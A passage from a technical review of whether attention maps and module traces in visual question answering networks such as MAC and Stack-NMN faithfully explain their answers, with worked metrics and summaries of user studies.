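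The largest omission from the attention maps is the direct route from the question to the classifier. A network that receives only the question gets 46.8% on CLEVR, so this route can't produce MAC's accuracy by itself, but it can contribute to an answer without appearing in the maps. Suppose the questions "What color is the cylinder?" and "What material is the cylinder?" are asked about the same image. In the basic cell, the control affects rᵢ and mᵢ only through the image weights, so the question can change the memory only by changing those weights. If the maps mark only the cylinder in both cases, both runs end with the same memory, and only q can lead the classifier to answer "red" to one question and "metal" to the other. TbD extracts the requested property in a separate, labelled operation, whereas MAC would do this inside the classifier, which produces no map.

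Hudson and Manning's ablation shows that a MAC network trained on the full dataset can do without the route, since removing it lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 97.8%. With a tenth of the data, removing it lowered accuracy by almost 20 points. Neither figure measures how much a standard MAC relies on the route, because both come from networks retrained without it.

In the version that reached 97.8%, the classifier has only the memory to distinguish the color question from the material question. By the published equations, the two memories can differ only if the image maps differ, so the maps must differ even though the relevant object is the same. The network must therefore encode the type of question in where it attends, much as L2X encoded a digit in the position of a pixel. The standard network doesn't need such a code because its classifier also receives q directly, which may make its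 image maps easier to read. A test would be to keep the maps of one question and give the classifier the q of another. If the answer changes from "red" to "metal", the last step takes place outside the maps.

Marois and colleagues give an example of an error that occurs after the attention step and so does not show in the maps. They trained MAC on CoGenT's Condition A, in which no cylinder is gray, and then asked it for the shape of a gray cylinder. The image map marked the correct object, but the network answered "cube". In a second example, the network had to name the color of a green cube, and the map does reveal the mistake, because it marked a nearby gray cylinder instead.

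### The evidence from pictures

Hudson and Manning base their case for interpretability on selected attention maps. In one example, the network attends to a green ball, then the red cylinder to its left, then a yellow cylinder, skipping other red rubber objects. They call this strong evidence that the network can follow a chain of relations. The example shows that such sequences occur, but they don't report how often, and they didn't alter a map to test whether the answer depended on it.

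The pictures may also make the network that reached 98.9% accuracy look more interpretable than it is. That network used 12 steps, but where Hudson and Manning state how many steps a pictured network used, the number is three, four or six. Khan, Kuehne and colleagues (2021), in *Found a Reason for me?*, mention a recommendation to use four to six steps for interpretable maps. In their own measurements, accuracy improved as the number of steps rose, but the maps fitted the relevant objects less closely.

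Later papers on MAC also relied on examples. Selvakumar and colleagues use them to support their claim that the maps let them "track the causal chain of reasoning". In *Understanding Attention for Vision-and-Language Tasks*, Cao, Han and colleagues (2022) trained MAC with seven formulas for scoring image regions. Accuracy ranged from 95.9% to 97.3%, and they compared the best and worst versions on two questions. In both, the better version attended to the right objects and answered correctly, while the worse version did neither. This would be expected if the answers depend on the maps, but two questions on which both fail together can't establish that they do.

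A convincing attention map can also mislead. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) describes an experiment in which people predicted whether another VQA system would answer correctly. They were right 57.18% of the time without attention maps and 56.87% with them.

### Five seeds and the length of a path

In *Learning Dynamics of Attention*, Kim and Lee (2019) trained MAC five times at each of several lengths, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. The five 12-step networks were about equally accurate, but their attention sequences differed greatly. For the question "Are there more green blocks than shiny cubes?", the networks attended to the two groups in different orders and switched between them in different ways. Kim and Lee show the five sets of maps for this question only, so it is unclear how much the sequences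 vary across CLEVR. *IMoRe* (2025), which builds on MAC to answer questions about human motion, also names ambiguity and variability from step to step as a drawback of soft attention over words.

Kim and Lee wanted maps that move less. MAC computes the scores behind each word map afresh. Their variant, DAFT, treats the scores as a quantity that changes continuously over time:

a(t₁) = a(t₀) + ∫ f(a(t), t) dt, from t₀ to t₁

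A small network f, which also receives the question, determines the rate of change, and attention starts out spread evenly over the words. To compare the two, Kim and Lee introduced the Total Length of Transition (TLT), which adds up how far the word map moves between consecutive steps. For a network with T steps,

TLT = Σₜ JSD(pₜ, pₜ₊₁), for t = 1 to T − 1

where pₜ is the word map at step t. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. With p̄ as the average of p and p′, it is

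JSD(p, p′) = ½ Σₛ pₛ log₂(pₛ / p̄ₛ) + ½ Σₛ p′ₛ log₂(p′ₛ / p̄ₛ)

It is 0 if the two maps are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose a question has two words and attention moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and both halves of the formula come to the same value, so the result is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53

A four-step network makes three such transitions, so its TLT can't exceed 3. MAC averaged 2.06 and DAFT averaged 1.62. DAFT's average is about 0.54 per transition, close to the shift in the example. DAFT was also slightly more accurate with four steps (98.9% against 98.6%), and its TLT stayed roughly level as Kim and Lee added steps, while MAC's kept rising. On the question about green blocks, all five DAFT networks attended to the shiny cubes first and the green blocks second.

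These maps are easier to follow, and Kim and Lee justify the approach on that basis, citing research showing that people prefer simple descriptions. But TLT does not measure faithfulness, because its formula includes only the maps, not the answer or anything else the network computes. A network whose attention stays on the word "the" throughout has a TLT of 0 whether or not it uses its maps. Smoothing also restricts only the maps, which are the visible part of the computation, and leaves the memory vector as free as before.

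TLT also fails to capture the kind of shortcut that motivated it. Kim and Lee begin with the question "What color is the cube nearest to the cylinder?" for an image in which every cube is brown. An efficient network could skip the search for the nearest cube. But the word maps in both MAC and DAFT depend only on the question, so a question's TLT is the same for every image, even one in which all the cubes match. For text classifiers, *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) similarly proposes three ways to make attention maps more like human reasoning. It states that its aim is plausibility and that attention guarantees neither plausibility nor faithfulness.

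The variation between seeds doesn't prove that MAC's maps are unfaithful. A person comparing the number of green blocks with the number of shiny cubes can start with either group. Two networks may also start with different groups, and each trace can be accurate for the network that produced it. Inferring unfaithfulness from this variation requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Nothing guarantees this for separately trained networks, and it is probably false on a task with several correct procedures.

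If retraining changes the sequence, a published map is evidence about the network that produced it, not about how MAC in general solves the problem. It would be more worrying if a single network's maps could change without affecting its answer.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) carried out that experiment on text in *Attention is not Explanation*. Their networks read a passage in both directions, attend to its words and then predict, for example, whether a film review is positive. They argue that if attention explains the prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

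For the first condition, Jain and Wallace compared attention with the gradient of the prediction for each word, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Average correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 for a simple network that processes each word separately. They suspect the correlations were lower because the reading network blends information from the whole passage into each word's vector, which the attention map then assigns to a single word. MAC's control unit also attends to vectors of this kind.

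For the second, they kept the trained network and the text fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference. They also searched for the most different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, within 0.01 for classification. For one negative review, the original attention was concentrated on "waste", but a map concentrated on "was" gave the same prediction. Exceptions included predictions of diabetes from hospital records, where moving attention away from the words that indicated diabetes did change the output.

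In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had found a separate set of attention weights for each text without showing that any trained network would produce them. A network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learns together with all its others. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one possible.

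They proposed four tests of their own:

- Replace attention with uniform weights and retrain. On a task that separates world news from business news, the score (F1, where 1 is perfect) barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention there isn't needed and can't explain much. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- Train the network with several seeds and use the variation between them as a baseline for how different two maps normally are.
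- Give the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. For film reviews, the original weights led to a score of 0.905, against 0.863 for uniform weights.
- Train a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible.

The last test produced such networks, so alternative maps exist even under the stricter rules. But these maps were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's, and the simpler network performed poorly with them, scoring only 0.700 on film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that ordinary attention captures something real about which words matter. They also say their results should give pause to anyone looking for the one true, faithful explanation.

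The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they test different things. Changing the weights inside one network and recording its answer tests whether the network uses those weights causally, and for that test it matters little whether the network would ever have produced the new weights. That objection has more force against the further claim that the altered map is an equally good explanation. A second network with different maps, like Kim and Lee's seeds, gives little evidence about whether the first network's maps describe the first network.

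In some cases, Jain and Wallace's results can also reflect redundant evidence in the text rather than a flaw in attention maps. A negative review may contain a dozen critical phrases, so moving attention from one to another should leave the prediction unchanged. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that several explanations may be valid at once. Redundancy can't explain a map that concentrates on "was", unless that word's vector also encodes the meaning of its neighbors, in which case the heat map is still misleading.

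Later papers have mostly taken one side of the argument or the other, though both sides recommend running experiments rather than only inspecting attention weights. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, reports a consensus that attention provides at least "an" explanation, but the field is more divided than that. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that attention weights can't establish causes unless someone intervenes on the network. It cites transformer components that had high attention weights but were among the least important when researchers removed them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter but still tests its explanations by deleting the most attended sentences from a legal case and measuring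 how much the prediction changes.

### The same tests on MAC

Nobody appears to have published either set of tests on MAC. They would be easy to set up, and CLEVR suits them better than film reviews do because its questions are less redundant. If a question asks for the color of one cylinder, moving the attention map over the image to an object of another color should change the answer.

Jain and Wallace's version would shuffle the 196 image weights at one step of a trained MAC and record how the answer probabilities change, then repeat this for every step and for the word maps. It could also search for the sequence of maps that differs most from the original but leaves the answer unchanged. Changing the map in step 3 changes the memory, which changes the maps in steps 4 to 12, and the network may find the right object again. The experimenter would therefore have to choose whether to recompute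 the later maps or hold them fixed, a choice that doesn't arise with a single attention layer. Recomputing them measures the total effect of step 3, including any such recovery, while holding them fixed measures only what the step contributes through the memory. A step could matter by one measure and not the other, so the meaning of an unchanged answer would depend on which was used.

Existing results partially answer some of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests. For the word maps, the closest thing to a uniform baseline is the version that uses the whole question as control. Its accuracy drops to 80.7%, which suggests that the attention is necessary. The image maps can be judged mostly from the equations. With uniform image weights, every question about a picture would produce the same memory, and the classifier would have only q and a general summary of the image. A conventional network with about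 that much information scored 52.3% on CLEVR. MAC's answers must therefore depend on its image maps as a whole, a dependence that Jain and Wallace could not assume in their text networks. It is still unclear whether the maps of individual steps matter in the way the attended words imply.

Kim and Lee's networks could provide the seed baseline if someone measured the divergence between the maps of different seeds over all of CLEVR's validation questions. The adversarial test would train a second MAC to give the same answers as the first with maps as different as possible. If the second network succeeded while attending to empty background, that would show that MAC can answer accurately without producing sensible maps. Finding out whether the original network uses its own maps would still require intervening on that network.

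## Stack-NMN against MAC: what people can learn from a trace

Before 2018, the case that module networks and MAC are interpretable rested largely on example pictures. Hu, Andreas and colleagues wrote in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018) that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested whether such traces mean anything to people. They built a new module network, Stack-NMN, and asked people to judge its traces and MAC's. The raters found Stack-NMN's traces much clearer, but did little better than chance when they used either network's traces to guess whether it had answered correctly.

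### Soft layouts and a stack of maps

N2NMN needs reinforcement learning because it picks a single module at each step, and a discrete choice has no gradient. Stack-NMN instead runs all nine of its modules at every step and takes a weighted average of the results.

A controller modelled on MAC's control unit sets the weights. At step t it combines the question with its own previous output into a vector uₜ, and then computes

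wₜ = softmax(MLP(uₜ))

where MLP is a small neural network and wₜ contains one weight per module. The controller also attends to the words of the question and passes their weighted average to the modules as an instruction. A single Find module can therefore look for red things at one step and cubes at another, whereas TbD needs a separate module for each.

Find produces a map of the image without an input map. Transform turns one map into another, such as the area to the left of an object, and Filter, And and Or narrow or merge maps. Answer and Compare turn one or two maps into scores for the possible answers. NoOp does nothing, so short programs can use it to fill a fixed number of steps.

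The maps go onto a stack, a memory in which modules can reach only the most recent entries. To compare the number of cubes with the number of spheres, one Find step places a map of the cubes on the stack, another places a map of the spheres on top, and Compare removes both. Let Aᵢ be the map at position i, and let the pointer p be 1 at the top position and 0 elsewhere. To add a map z, the network moves the pointer up by one and sets

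Aᵢ ← Aᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + z pᵢ

Stack-NMN removes the top map from the stack by reading z = Σᵢ Aᵢpᵢ and moving the pointer down. These operations are only sums and products, so gradients can pass through them. Each module works on its own copy of the stack, and the next step starts from the average of the copies, weighted by wₜ. The final answer is the sum of the scores from Answer and Compare over all steps, weighted in the same way.

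Hu and colleagues chose a stack so that modules would behave like functions in a program, which exchange only arguments and results. Everything on Stack-NMN's stack is a map that a person can inspect, unlike MAC's memory, which is an unreadable vector. The instructions are less transparent because, as in MAC, the word vectors come from a network that reads the whole question.

Stack-NMN can learn from answers alone. If expert layouts are available, an extra loss term pushes wₜ toward the expert's module at each step. Its CLEVR accuracy was 96.5% with expert layouts and 93.0% without, a much smaller gap than N2NMN's. On the second version of the VQA dataset, which uses real photographs, its accuracy was 64.0% with expert layouts and 64.1% without.

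### Nearly one module at a time

The displayed trace names only the module with the highest weight at each step, so it would be misleading if the network blended several modules. After training, the network rarely blended them. The average entropy of the weights, which is zero when one module has all the weight, was 0.082 without expert layouts and 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ with them. These values correspond to more than 98% and more than 99.99% of the weight on one module, respectively.

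Hu and colleagues then forced the trained networks to use only the top module at each step. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.0% without expert layouts and from 96.5% to 94.8% with them. They conclude that Stack-NMN works much like earlier module networks and not as a mixture of experts.

That reading is fair for most questions, but a loss of three points means that for at least 3% of questions, the correct answer depended on modules that the trace leaves out. The loss with expert layouts is harder to explain. An average entropy of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ allows an even split between two modules in only about one step in 10,000, so very small weights must sometimes affect the answer, perhaps because some module outputs are very large.

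### Two tests with people

Both tests used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the clarity test, workers saw the maps and attended words for each step, along with the final answer. They rated how clear it was what the network was doing, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the prediction test, they saw the trace without the answer and guessed whether the network had answered correctly. The network had answered half of the examples correctly, so random guessing would score 0.5.

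| Network | Clarity | Correct guesses, with 95% margin | Interval | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, expert layouts | 3.47 | 0.545 ± 0.069 | 0.476 to 0.614 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, no expert layouts | 3.33 | 0.625 ± 0.067 | 0.558 to 0.692 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 0.565 ± 0.069 | 0.496 to 0.634 | 98.9% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in clarity between Stack-NMN and MAC. With 200 rated examples per network, the difference's margin of error would be below 0.3 points even if the ratings were as spread out as the scale allows. It is less certain that the modules caused the difference. MAC's traces always had 12 steps, more than Stack-NMN's average, and a long trace is harder to follow whatever it contains. Kim and Lee's four-step MAC was almost as accurate, so the comparison could have used shorter MAC traces.

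In the prediction test, only the interval for Stack-NMN without expert layouts excludes chance. The supplement to *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* reports 100 correct and 100 incorrect examples per network, but not how many people judged each one. The margins give a clue. For a proportion p of n independent judgements, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

and all three rows fit n ≈ 200. The likely inference is that each example received one judgement, which makes the numbers of correct guesses 109, 125 and 113. On that assumption, one more correct guess would have lifted MAC's interval above chance as well.

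These numbers don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that people can predict Stack-NMN's successes and failures better than those of other state-of-the-art models. The better version of Stack-NMN leads MAC by 6 points, but the margin of error on that difference is nearly 10 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point deficit to a 16-point lead. Reliably detecting a true gap of 6 points would take about 1,000 judgements per network. These margins also assume independent judgements, so the uncertainty is greater if a few workers judged most of the examples.

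The comparison also used different mistakes for each network. MAC gets about one CLEVR question in 90 wrong, so its 100 failures probably come from unusually difficult questions. Stack-NMN without expert layouts gets one in 14 wrong, and some of those errors may be much easier to spot. A fair comparison would need equally difficult questions for both networks.

### The clearest trace was the least useful

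The version with expert layouts received the highest clarity rating and the lowest prediction score. Hu and colleagues suspect that it overfits to the expert layouts. It may produce an "intuitive" layout by imitating its training data, while solving the problem in some other way. Without expert layouts, the network learns its layout only from training on the answers, so the layout may be closer to how the network works.

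Supervising the layout determines which module names appear in the trace, but not what the modules compute. A network that puts 99.99% of its weight on the listed modules does run them in that order, so its layout can mislead only if a module's output doesn't match its name, for instance because Find has already done Filter's work. Hu and colleagues did not test for this mismatch, though it could be tested by scoring the modules' attention maps against human annotation. Training on answers alone doesn't prevent the mismatch either.

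The 8-point gap between the two versions may also be due to chance, since the margin of error is again nearly 10 points. If the gap is real, a simpler explanation is that the version without expert layouts makes twice as many errors, and more of them may be obvious.

Later studies do support the broader idea that people can prefer explanations that help them less. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people written reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats. Some of the reasoning contained a planted error. Participants preferred explicit plans and lists of subproblems, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning.

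*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found something similar with difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Participants most often rated explanations helpful (83% of the time) when a different model had written them afterwards to defend the answer. They rated the model's actual reasoning text helpful only 56.5% of the time. With the explanations written to defend the answer, they accepted 58.0% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2% with no explanation.

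### What people can predict without a trace

Hu and colleagues compared participants' scores with chance, but people who see only the image and the question may already beat chance, because they can tell which questions are hard. The study had no such group for comparison, so even the score of 0.625 can't be attributed to the trace.

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) included a group that saw no explanations. The study's 280 participants each predicted whether an attention-based VQA network would correctly answer one of seven questions, such as "What color is the umbrella?", about 100 different images. Always guessing that the network was correct would have scored 58.29%. Participants with no explanation and no feedback scored 62.66%.

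Feedback helped much more. Participants who were told the result after each of 50 practice images scored about 13 points higher on the next 50 than those who were not. In a harder version, where they had to predict the network's exact answer, feedback raised their score from 21.27% to 51.11%. They had learned patterns in its answers, for example that it counts people poorly and tends to answer "no" when asked whether it is raining.

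Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried three kinds of explanation: attention maps over the image and question, gradient-based heat maps (Grad-CAM), and bars showing the network's confidence in its top five answers without naming them. None made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. When they piloted the tasks on themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

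The heat maps may still have contained useful information. A small neural network that received the question and general image features predicted failures with 65% accuracy. A similar network that received Grad-CAM maps instead of the image features reached 73.14%. So an explanation that doesn't help people may still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of their own answers also improved other models' predictions of the explaining models' behavior, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and treats this as evidence that the explanations are faithful.

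A larger VQA experiment was more favorable to explanations. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) ran more than 10,000 trials with 90 participants, 15 of them in a control group. Every explanation group predicted the system's correctness better than the control group, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the system was wrong. The experiment excluded yes/no and counting questions, which may partly explain why its result differed from the 2018 one.

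Some of their explanations, however, were not purely records of the computation, because they combined the network's attention map with object labels and descriptions that people had written for the image. Such an explanation can reveal that the network attended to the wrong object, but it can also mention facts the network never used. Participants' ratings were again a poor guide, since explanations they rated as more helpful went with better predictions when the system was right but worse predictions when it was wrong.

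In another experiment, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, asked people to rank four types of question by how well a network handles them. Attention maps raised the correlation between people's final rankings and the correct ranking from 0.611 to 0.921 for one network, but only from 0.757 to 0.805 for the other. Each group had ten people, so this is tentative evidence that traces can help people learn what a network is generally good at, which is different from understanding how it reached a particular answer.

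### Recent studies with a control group

Palod and colleagues included a baseline that the Stack-NMN experiment lacked, in which participants saw only the answer. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants judged 53.8% of all answers correctly in the baseline and 60.4% when they also saw the reasoning text. Palod and colleagues describe reasoning text as persuasive but not informative, though their figures suggest it was somewhat informative. Participants who saw it accepted 75.0% of correct answers, compared with 60.4% for those who didn't, while both groups accepted about 54% of wrong answers. However, each group made only 200 judgements, as in the Stack-NMN test, so the overall difference of 6.6 points could again be due to chance.

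Another problem is that participants can sometimes answer the question themselves. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of whether accurate explanations help people all used image tasks, where intuition can make up for a poor explanation. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) prevented this by hiding the image, partly with blind and low-vision users in mind. Participants saw a question, a vision-language model's answer and its written explanation. On a set where half the answers were wrong, they judged 59.1% correctly, excluding "unsure" responses, and accepted 60.7% of the wrong answers.

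A random number labelled as the AI's confidence left people's accuracy almost unchanged, at 59.9%. A score based on whether the explanation's details matched the image and whether they ruled out other answers raised accuracy to 70.2%. Here, people benefited more from a separate check on the explanation than from the explanation itself.

Explanations can also increase people's confidence far more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

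### Prediction and faithfulness

Predicting when a system will succeed helps people decide when to rely on it. As a test of faithfulness, however, it can pass an unfaithful trace or fail a faithful one.

In the earlier example, a network guesses "2" from the question while its modules correctly mark two black dogs. Someone who sees the maps will expect a correct answer, and will be right, although the maps played no part in it. This can hold over many images, because blur, clutter and bad light can spoil the maps and the answer separately. Bad maps will then accompany wrong answers even if the network never uses the maps. So when people correctly predict from the maps whether the network will be right, that doesn't show that the maps affect its answers.

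The opposite can happen in the network whose find step marks only the black dogs. A reader notices that find has missed the white dog and predicts a failure, but the answer is correct. The reader predicts wrongly here because the step's label is misleading. But a reader can also predict wrongly from an accurate trace, because it is too long to follow or because the error occurs after the last map, as with MAC's gray cylinder.

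Predicting a network's exact answer is harder than predicting whether it will be right, especially when the answer is wrong. If people can tell from a trace that a network will answer "3" when the correct answer is 2, question difficulty alone can't explain their prediction. They may still have learned patterns in the network's answers, as Chandrasekaran's participants did, so the test needs a control group with the same experience but no trace. As a further control, researchers could show some participants the trace of a different network that gave the same answer.

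The design of the system also affects how much people can infer. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about scanned documents by selecting a region of the page, cropping it and reading the answer from the crop alone. In a test with 17 people, participants reliably told its correct predictions from its incorrect ones. They could read the crop and check whether it answered the question, and the answer could not have come from elsewhere on the page. The restriction lowered accuracy, however. On one large dataset the system answered 61% of questions correctly, against 80% for an unrestricted model. CLEVR questions also can rarely be answered by reading a single region.

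A more direct approach is to ask people about causes. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from the reasoning of two language models and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They then asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences had affected the later one. The average score was 29%, where chance is 25%, and nobody reached 50%. Part of the difficulty may come from how these models continue text rather than how they solve problems. In one example, the sentence that affected the later one was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which few readers would consider a reason.

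The same test would suit Stack-NMN, whose steps have more definite roles than MAC's. An experimenter could blank one map on the stack at a time, record which maps change the answer when blanked, and ask people to identify them from the trace. Their score would show whether they understood which steps the answer depends on. Neither clarity ratings nor guesses about whether the model will answer correctly can measure this.

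## Checking each module's output against human annotation

Hu and colleagues asked people whether Stack-NMN's steps looked clear, but not whether its Find module had found the right objects. Subramanian and colleagues checked this in 2020 on a module network for real photographs. For each step, experts drew boxes around the objects that the module should have marked, and the researchers compared these with the boxes it did mark. They call the score module-wise faithfulness, and it runs from 0 to 1. Their most accurate module network, which judged 71.2% of sentences correctly, scored 0.11.

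### Visual-NMN and its programs

The network, Visual-NMN, performs the NLVR2 task of judging whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. An object detector first proposes 36 boxes per photograph. LXMERT, a large pretrained network, then processes the boxes together with the sentence and produces a vector for every box and every word. From these vectors, four types of module compute a probability for each box:

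- find[dog] should mark the dogs.
- filter[black] should keep the black objects among those it receives.
- with-relation should keep the objects that stand in a given relation to others.
- relocate should move from an object to something connected with it, for instance from a dog to its tongue.

A count module turns the probabilities into a number, and the remaining modules use fixed formulas. For "All the dogs are black", the program is `equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`. Every program contains a count, because even a claim that something exists is tested by checking whether the count is at least one.

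A wrong program can cause a wrong step, so Subramanian and colleagues gave the network correct programs in training and testing, including the words each module should attend to. They generated the programs automatically from sentences that crowdworkers had split into steps, which yielded 26,311 training examples and 5,772 development examples. A few programs are clumsy. For "the right image contains a brown dog with its tongue extended", the program finds the extended tongue of a brown dog and then checks whether a brown dog is "with" that tongue. Such programs make learning harder, but any remaining errors come mainly from the modules. The experts annotated the correct output of every module for 536 of the development examples.

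### Scoring one output by hand

A proposed box almost never coincides exactly with a hand-drawn one. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Subramanian and colleagues count two boxes as aligned if their IoU exceeds 0.5, and a box as selected if the module gives it a probability above 0.5. Then

precision = selected boxes aligned with an annotated box / all selected boxes

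recall = annotated boxes aligned with a selected box / all annotated boxes

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a photograph shows a terrier and a spaniel on a sofa, and find[dogs] returns these probabilities for five of the proposed boxes and almost nothing for the rest:

| Proposed box | Highest IoU with an annotated dog | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier, tight fit | 0.82 | 0.95 | selected, correct |
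| Terrier, loose fit | 0.61 | 0.70 | selected, correct |
| Spaniel's head and chest | 0.45 | 0.80 | selected, wrong |
| Whole spaniel | 0.75 | 0.40 | not selected |
| Cushion | 0 | 0.20 | not selected |

Two of the three selected boxes are correct, so precision is 0.67. Only one of the two dogs has a matching box, so recall is 0.50, and F1 is 0.57. The numerators differ because both correct boxes cover the same dog, the terrier. If recall also counted proposed boxes, an image with one dog and five correct boxes would have a recall of 5.

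The example also shows how much the thresholds affect the score. The box on the spaniel's head counts as an error although it is clearly on a dog. If the probability for the whole spaniel increased from 0.40 to 0.51, F1 would rise to 0.86.

Subramanian and colleagues compute precision, recall and F1 for each example, then average each over all examples. The average F1 can therefore be lower than both average precision and average recall. Suppose the find module marks one of ten dogs in the first photograph and nothing else, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.1. In the second, it marks 20 boxes, and two of them correctly cover the only two dogs, so precision is 0.1 and recall is 1. Average precision and average recall are both 0.55, but F1 is 0.18 for each photograph because it stays close to the lower of the two values.

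The network with the score of 0.11 has this pattern, with an average precision and recall of 0.39. When the researchers pooled the boxes from all examples, its precision was only 0.069, so more than nine in ten of the boxes it selected were wrong.

### What the networks scored

The networks in the table differ in their counting module, in whether the *find* and *filter* modules had extra pretraining, and in whether each module could use the whole sentence.

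| Network | Accuracy | Overall F1 | find | filter | with-relation | relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Graph-count, unattended words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Graph-count, pretraining | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
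| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Ceiling | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The ceiling is below 1 because the detector does not propose a suitable box for every annotated object. LXMERT without modules reached 71.7% accuracy.

The best combination scored more than four times as high as the first network (permutation test, p < 0.001), but only about half as high as the available boxes allow. It also lost 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, which Subramanian and colleagues describe as minimal. However, guessing gets about half of these true-or-false examples right, so the network lost roughly an eighth of its advantage over chance.

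The size of the improvement depends on the scoring method, but its direction doesn't:

| Scoring method | Layer-count | Best combination | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 averaged over examples | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| F1 from all boxes pooled | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| F1 averaged over single uses of a module | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Averaged over examples, near misses not penalized | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

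Relocate is the exception, with no clear evidence of improvement. Its score fell from 0.27 to 0.21 by the main method but rose from 0.05 to 0.11 by the pooled method. It had no pretraining of its own, and it has to mark small things such as tongues and spots. Its annotated boxes cover 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for find.

Scores were also low for rare objects. In the best network, find[dogs] scored 0.71, but the score was 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. Low scores like these probably reflect weak detection more than modules performing each other's operations.

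### Why the remedies work

The first remedy concerns only the counting module. Layer-count receives the probability pᵢ and the image features vᵢ of every box, and computes

count = FF₁(LayerNorm(FF₂(Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ)))

where FF₁ and FF₂ are small neural networks and LayerNorm rescales the values between them. The weighted sum contains information about what is in the photographs even when the probabilities are poor, so this module can learn to find and filter objects by itself. In one example from the paper, find gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, yet count returned the correct number, three.

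Sum-count adds up the probabilities. It has no parameters and no access to the image, so training can correct a wrong count only by changing the probabilities. Replacing Layer-count with Sum-count raised the overall F1 from 0.11 to 0.28, which is good evidence that Layer-count had been doing some of the earlier steps' work.

Summing the box probabilities counts a dog twice if two boxes cover it, and counts a dog that isn't there if twenty boxes each have a probability of 5%. Graph-count, which Subramanian and colleagues took from earlier work on counting, learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore low probabilities. It has fewer than 300 parameters and, like the sum, does not use image features. It recovered 1.2 points of accuracy and left the overall F1 at 0.28.

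Even with these counters, most of the marks were wrong, while almost 70% of the answers were right. One likely reason is that LXMERT runs before all the modules and can solve the task nearly as well without them. The box vectors may already contain information about whether the sentence is true. If so, Find only has to produce probabilities that add up to the right number, whichever boxes it assigns them to.

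The second remedy is to pretrain the find and filter modules with direct feedback. Subramanian and colleagues used GQA questions such as "Are there any red cars?", for which people had already annotated the objects in the photographs. They treated proposed boxes with an IoU above 0.75 as positive examples and those below 0.25 as negative ones, and added a loss that penalized wrong probabilities. The score rose to 0.36, and accuracy did not fall. The with-relation module had no such labels but also improved, from 0.37 to 0.42, presumably because its input was better.

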